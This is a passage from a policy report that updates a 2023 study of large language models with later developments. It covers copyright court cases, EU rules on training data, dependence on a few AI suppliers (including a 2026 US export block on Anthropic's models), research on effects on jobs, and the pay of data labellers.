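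OpenAI must now avoid further infringements even though it can't easily remove the lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that providers may have to filter output, buy licences or retrain later versions. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that the judges also refused to shift the blame to users who had typed in simple prompts. GEMA did not win on personality rights, however, because according to MME (2026) the court did not see a serious infringement in lyrics that the chatbot had altered by hallucinating.

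The decision concerned only a limited set of lyrics, as OpenAI told Euronews (2025), but the same reasoning would apply to any protected text that a model can reproduce. OpenAI appealed in December, and the case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The same Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, a US company whose system generates songs. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the case concerned six hits, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted having used during development. The court prohibited Suno from copying the works or training on them without permission, and ordered it to disclose its profits from them. According to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026), Suno owes the composers damages, but the final amount is still open and the judgment can be appealed.

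Three months later an adviser to the EU Court of Justice took a more permissive view of training. The Hungarian publisher Like Company had sued Google over the chatbot Gemini, and a Budapest court had referred the case to the EU court. In an opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges that the exception for text and data mining generally allows developers to train language models on protected works (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Developers must have lawful access to the works, however, so they can't take texts from obvious pirate sites (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026).

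Szpunar's opinion is not binding, and he doesn't want the court to rule on training in this case. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, so he considers the questions about training hypothetical. He answers them anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), but reserves the right to refine his views in later cases. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) also urged the court to be cautious in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice in full, Albrecht's first copyright question will formally stay open, though the opinion would still help developers in later disputes. In the United States, where developers rely on the general defence of fair use, two lower courts had accepted it for AI training by July 2025.

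Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, they must list the main datasets and the web domains from which they took the most material. These summaries meet part of Albrecht's demand for more transparency about data. A large newspaper may find its website in one, but the author of a single article usually can't tell whether a developer used that article.

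### Output that competes with its source

Albrecht's copyright chapter does not cover chatbots that fetch articles from the web while answering, which is Like Company's main complaint. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* describes the prompt behind the dispute, in which a user asked for a summary of an article about the singer Kozsó, who planned to put dolphins into Lake Balaton. The chatbot gave a detailed answer.

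Szpunar proposes to protect the publisher's wording and leave the facts free for anyone to use. He would judge whether an answer infringes the publisher's right against copying by considering whether the chatbot got round a barrier such as a paywall, and whether the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. On the second point, a short account of the dolphin plan would probably be harmless, but a close retelling of the article might not be. The provider would be responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

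Connecting chatbots to the web has created a new copyright dispute, over the publishers' pages they fetch. A provider can comply with a judgment here more easily than in a dispute over memorisation, because it can stop fetching a publisher's pages immediately, without changing the model.

### Who owns the output, and what may users enter?

German law was already clear in 2023 that only a human can claim copyright. Albrecht thought a user might still have a claim to a text from ChatGPT if the prompt was so detailed that it contained the essential creative decisions about the result. He doesn't say how detailed the prompt must be, and the GEMA rulings and Szpunar's opinion don't settle this either, because they deal with the rights of people whose works were used for training.

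Albrecht wrote that if source material survives largely unchanged in the output, its owners keep their rights, and that users can hardly recognise such passages without references. A Munich court applied the principle about owners' rights to song lyrics and held OpenAI liable. This gave some relief to users who type in an ordinary question and can't know that the answer reproduces someone else's work. A user who then publishes the answer could still face a claim from the rights holder.

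Copyright also raises the question of whether people may enter other people's texts as prompts. Albrecht considered it unlawful for a teacher to have ChatGPT grade a student's exam paper, because the paper is protected by copyright and OpenAI's terms of use reserved the right to use whatever people typed in. Users can exclude their conversations from training, which weakens this argument, but the teacher would still be sending a copy of the work to an outside company. None of the court cases since then has dealt with this situation. It is still safest for teachers to ask the student's permission first and remove the name.

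## Dependence on a few companies, and changes in work

Albrecht sees a risk of dependence on the few companies that can afford to train large language models. A school or a newspaper can rent access to a model but can't afford to train its own. He discusses work separately, starting from the office tasks that the models could take over.

### Why few companies can compete

Albrecht describes how market concentration reinforces itself. Training a model requires large, specialised data centres, so only companies with a lot of money can do it, and most of these already have great market power. They build the models into products that many people use. Data from this use help them improve the next model, which extends their lead. Universities have less data, less computing power and fewer specialists, so public research falls behind. Fecher and Schulz compare this with scientific publishing, where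 researchers came to depend on a few large publishers.

Microsoft invested about 1 billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and another 10 billion in January 2023. In return, OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Microsoft secured a large share of any profits, up to a hundred times its total investment. Microsoft could also put OpenAI's models into Word, Excel and the search engine Bing. Some researchers considered it ethically questionable for one company to combine several near-monopolies in this way.

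Albrecht also cites a count that attributes the 24 best-known generative models, for text, images, sound, video and code, to only five companies: OpenAI, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, Meta, Runway and Nvidia. This is weak evidence of market power, because the count doesn't measure how many people used each model, and a list of the best-known models favours companies that are good at publicity. But the number of independent suppliers can also look larger than it is. For example, Mindverse, a Berlin company, sold help with writing in German but gave its customers access to OpenAI's systems.

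The leading companies now spend far more. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay its competitor xAI 1.25 billion dollars a month until 2029 for computing capacity. At that rate, Microsoft's 10 billion would cover eight months. Anthropic, which was not among the five companies in the count, now builds some of the strongest models, alongside OpenAI and Google. A newcomer can therefore still reach the top if it raises enough money, but money doesn't guarantee success. Meta planned to invest 125 billion dollars in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still lagged behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

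### What Germany could do about it in 2023

Albrecht names only one response to this dependence, LEAM (Large European AI Models), an initiative to build up Europe's capacity to develop such models. Elsewhere he mentions two other projects. Aleph Alpha, a company in Heidelberg, had developed a model called Luminous-supreme that did better than GPT-3 in some tests, and it planned a model more than four times as large for 2023. A publicly funded group of more than 1,000 researchers developed the open model BLOOM, deliberately trained it on texts in many languages, and let other researchers use it freely.

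These projects offer different kinds of independence. German courts and authorities can hold a German supplier to account, while an open model lets users run a copy that nobody else can switch off. Neither helps much with a task that only the best American models can do.

Tina Klüwer and Rasmus Rothe spoke for the association of AI companies at the committee's expert session. In *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT*, Klüwer (2023) warned that American and Chinese corporations controlled almost all the infrastructure. Everyone else only built applications on top of it, so these corporations set the rules and kept the income from the underlying models. Investors had put just under 30 million euros into Aleph Alpha, while Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI. Klüwer thought Europe could still keep up, but not for much longer.

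In *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*, Rothe saw an acute danger that strict regulation would drive model development out of Europe. He asked lawmakers to hold back in the short term to leave room for development. The association's members stood to gain from both investment and light regulation, but Klüwer's comparison of the sums is hard to dismiss.

She also wanted German industry to use more AI. In a survey by the digital industry association Bitkom, only 9% of German companies said they used it in 2022, and the share considering it had fallen from 30% to 25% in a year. These aims conflict in the short run, because companies become more dependent on American models if they adopt them before good European ones exist.

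### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut the models down worldwide because it could not check the nationality of so many users. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

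The department relaxed the order after two weeks, letting a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

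European users probably lost little. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable 5 and remained available, and European authorities had not yet built the leading American models deeply into their work. Cyber defence was the main exception, because defenders need strong models to find weaknesses before attackers do. The department's security argument was also doubtful. It acted because of a technique for exploiting software flaws, but according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

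The political reaction was much stronger. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi 2026: *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Bitkom saw the block as proof of how much Germany and Europe depend on the United States for powerful models (*US-Sperre für KI-Software löst Sorgen in Digitalbranche aus*, 2026). Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune that Europeans had always known about this dependence but had never quite felt it (*Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI*, 2026).

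Albrecht was right about the dependence on a few companies, but his explanation, based on the cost of training and the suppliers' market power, left out government intervention. In June 2026 the US government cut off an American supplier's customers, against the supplier's commercial interest. Europeans could switch to OpenAI, which limited the harm, but they could not have done so if Washington had restricted all American suppliers at once. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argues that the government now has a licensing system for the most powerful models that is voluntary in name only. American companies may lose business as a result. An industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

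### Chinese models and European plans

European companies can also get models from a source that the US government can't cut off. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now come from China. Albrecht had little reason to expect this in 2023. In a footnote he mentions the Chinese search company Baidu, which had announced a live demonstration of its chatbot that March but showed a recording instead.

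The strongest Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund. A company that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the American or Chinese government decides, provided it has the computers to run it. But the company may not get the next version, and it must check the model for biases itself. For tasks that don't require the best model, German companies now depend less on American suppliers than they did in 2023, mostly because of Chinese rather than European developers.

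Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing to build large language models when the Canadian company Cohere moved to take it over, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. The companies announced the plan in April 2026, with 500 million euros in financing from the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl (Schwarz Digits, *Sovereign AI for the World*, 2026). They signed the agreement, reportedly worth 20 billion dollars, on 16 September (Deutscher, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, 2026).

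The merged company will be called Cohere and have head offices in Toronto and Berlin, with research in Heidelberg, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). As of September, regulators had not yet approved the merger. Customers can run Cohere's models on their own computers, which protects them from a sudden cut-off better than the location of a head office does. Aleph Alpha still develops some models, and in October it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

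The EU is now also pursuing LEAM's aim of building up European capacity. On 3 June, nine days before the American order, the European Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty that covers cloud computing, AI and semiconductors. But AI Frontiers criticises the EU for scaling down its plans for AI gigafactories (very large data centres) and for repeatedly delaying a law on cloud computing and AI. The Schwarz Group is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. Customers of such a centre would not have to rely on American cloud companies, but the US government could still restrict the supply of chips as long as they come from the American company Nvidia.

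### Exposed jobs

Albrecht describes a scenario in which office software has a built-in AI assistant, a feature Microsoft and Google had both announced. The assistant could take the minutes of a meeting, assign tasks to employees and write a progress report from the morning's emails. The people most affected would include programmers, analysts, lawyers, journalists and creative workers, who had been largely unaffected by earlier waves of automation.

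One of his sources is *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for OpenAI. They took about 19,000 tasks in 1,016 occupations from a US government database. Human raters, and separately GPT-4, classed a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. About 80% of US workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% had jobs in which at least half were.

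The estimate includes software that companies would still have to build around the models. The raters judged descriptions of tasks without watching anyone do them. The exposure figures don't show whether a lawyer with many exposed tasks will handle more cases, charge less or lose her job.

Albrecht reports an expectation that work would change, profoundly in some industries, but machines would not replace it. IBM's AI system Watson had disappointed many hopes, and companies have to pay for the technology and staff training before they gain anything. Software developers also do much more than write code, such as checking its quality and preparing it for reuse. His sources worried less about unemployment than about growing competition and stress, which could worsen working conditions. He adds that the effects on workers depend on the ethical and legal standards under which companies develop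 and use the systems.

Klüwer thought employers would need fewer people in occupations that are easy to automate, but she did not expect whole occupations to disappear at once. She also thought AI could make up for unfilled posts in occupations that are short of staff.

### Output and employment

Programmers record each change they make to shared code, so researchers can measure what they produce. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies gave randomly chosen developers an AI coding assistant, and those who used it completed about 26% more tasks.

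A firm whose developers get more done could dismiss staff, take on more projects or stop hiring, so higher output alone doesn't determine what happens to developers' jobs.

US firms appear to be employing fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) combined payroll records from ADP with Eloundou and colleagues' estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison allowed for shocks to individual firms, but it was not an experiment, so AI may not be the only cause.

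Research from Denmark is more reassuring. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours. The data end in 2024, when the models were much weaker than they are now.

In a 2025 survey by the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, about 27% of German companies expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, and only about 5% expected additional jobs. The IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, projected in November 2025 that wider use of AI would leave total employment roughly unchanged over 15 years, while about 1.6 million jobs would disappear or be newly created. If the IAB is right, the expectation that Albrecht relays will hold for the labour market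 as a whole, even though some people will lose their jobs.

### The workers who label harmful text

To train a separate model to recognise hate speech, glorified violence and other unwanted output, OpenAI needed examples that people had read and labelled. A contractor's workers in Kenya did this for very low pay, and Albrecht notes that some of the work was psychologically very distressing. His source is Billy Perrigo's January 2023 investigation for *Time*, which put their take-home pay at roughly 1.32 to 2 dollars an hour. The texts included descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide.

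Albrecht discusses these workers under sustainability, along with the people who labelled pictures for earlier image recognition systems through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Such workers usually have no prospect of training or promotion. His scenario for work omits them because it begins with companies that use a finished system, and estimates of exposed jobs in the United States also leave them out. Their conditions are easier to improve than many of the technology's other effects, because a developer can write minimum pay and psychological support into its contracts.

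### Unequal skills and the price of access

Albrecht expected language models to increase inequality partly because people need skills to use them well. Strong pupils had often gained more than weak pupils from earlier digital tools. A chatbot could also narrow the gap by helping children who get little support at home, but the first reports from schools pointed towards greater inequality.

Later studies of adults found that different groups benefited from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, who resolved about 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant. The less experienced and less skilled agents gained most. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Those whose businesses were already doing well improved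 their results by about 15%, while the others did about 8% worse.

The difference may come from how much the users had to judge for themselves. The support agents received suggested replies for a narrow set of problems, whereas the business owners had to decide which advice suited their business. This would fit Albrecht's view that people can use the models responsibly only where they can assess the output.

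Albrecht's second reason is that he expects the cost of use to rise. He refers in the summary to his chapter on business, but that chapter contains no argument for this. It describes a free basic version of ChatGPT, a paid subscription, and charges for companies based on the amount of text processed. He may have reasoned that OpenAI would eventually have to recover its high costs.

However, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a broad knowledge test fell from 20 dollars per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024.

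OpenAI charged 20 dollars a month for its first ChatGPT subscription in February 2023, and in December 2024 it added one for 200 dollars. People with little money can now use models that are much better than the ChatGPT of 2023, but they may still be at a disadvantage when they compete for a job or a contract with someone who can pay for the newest model.
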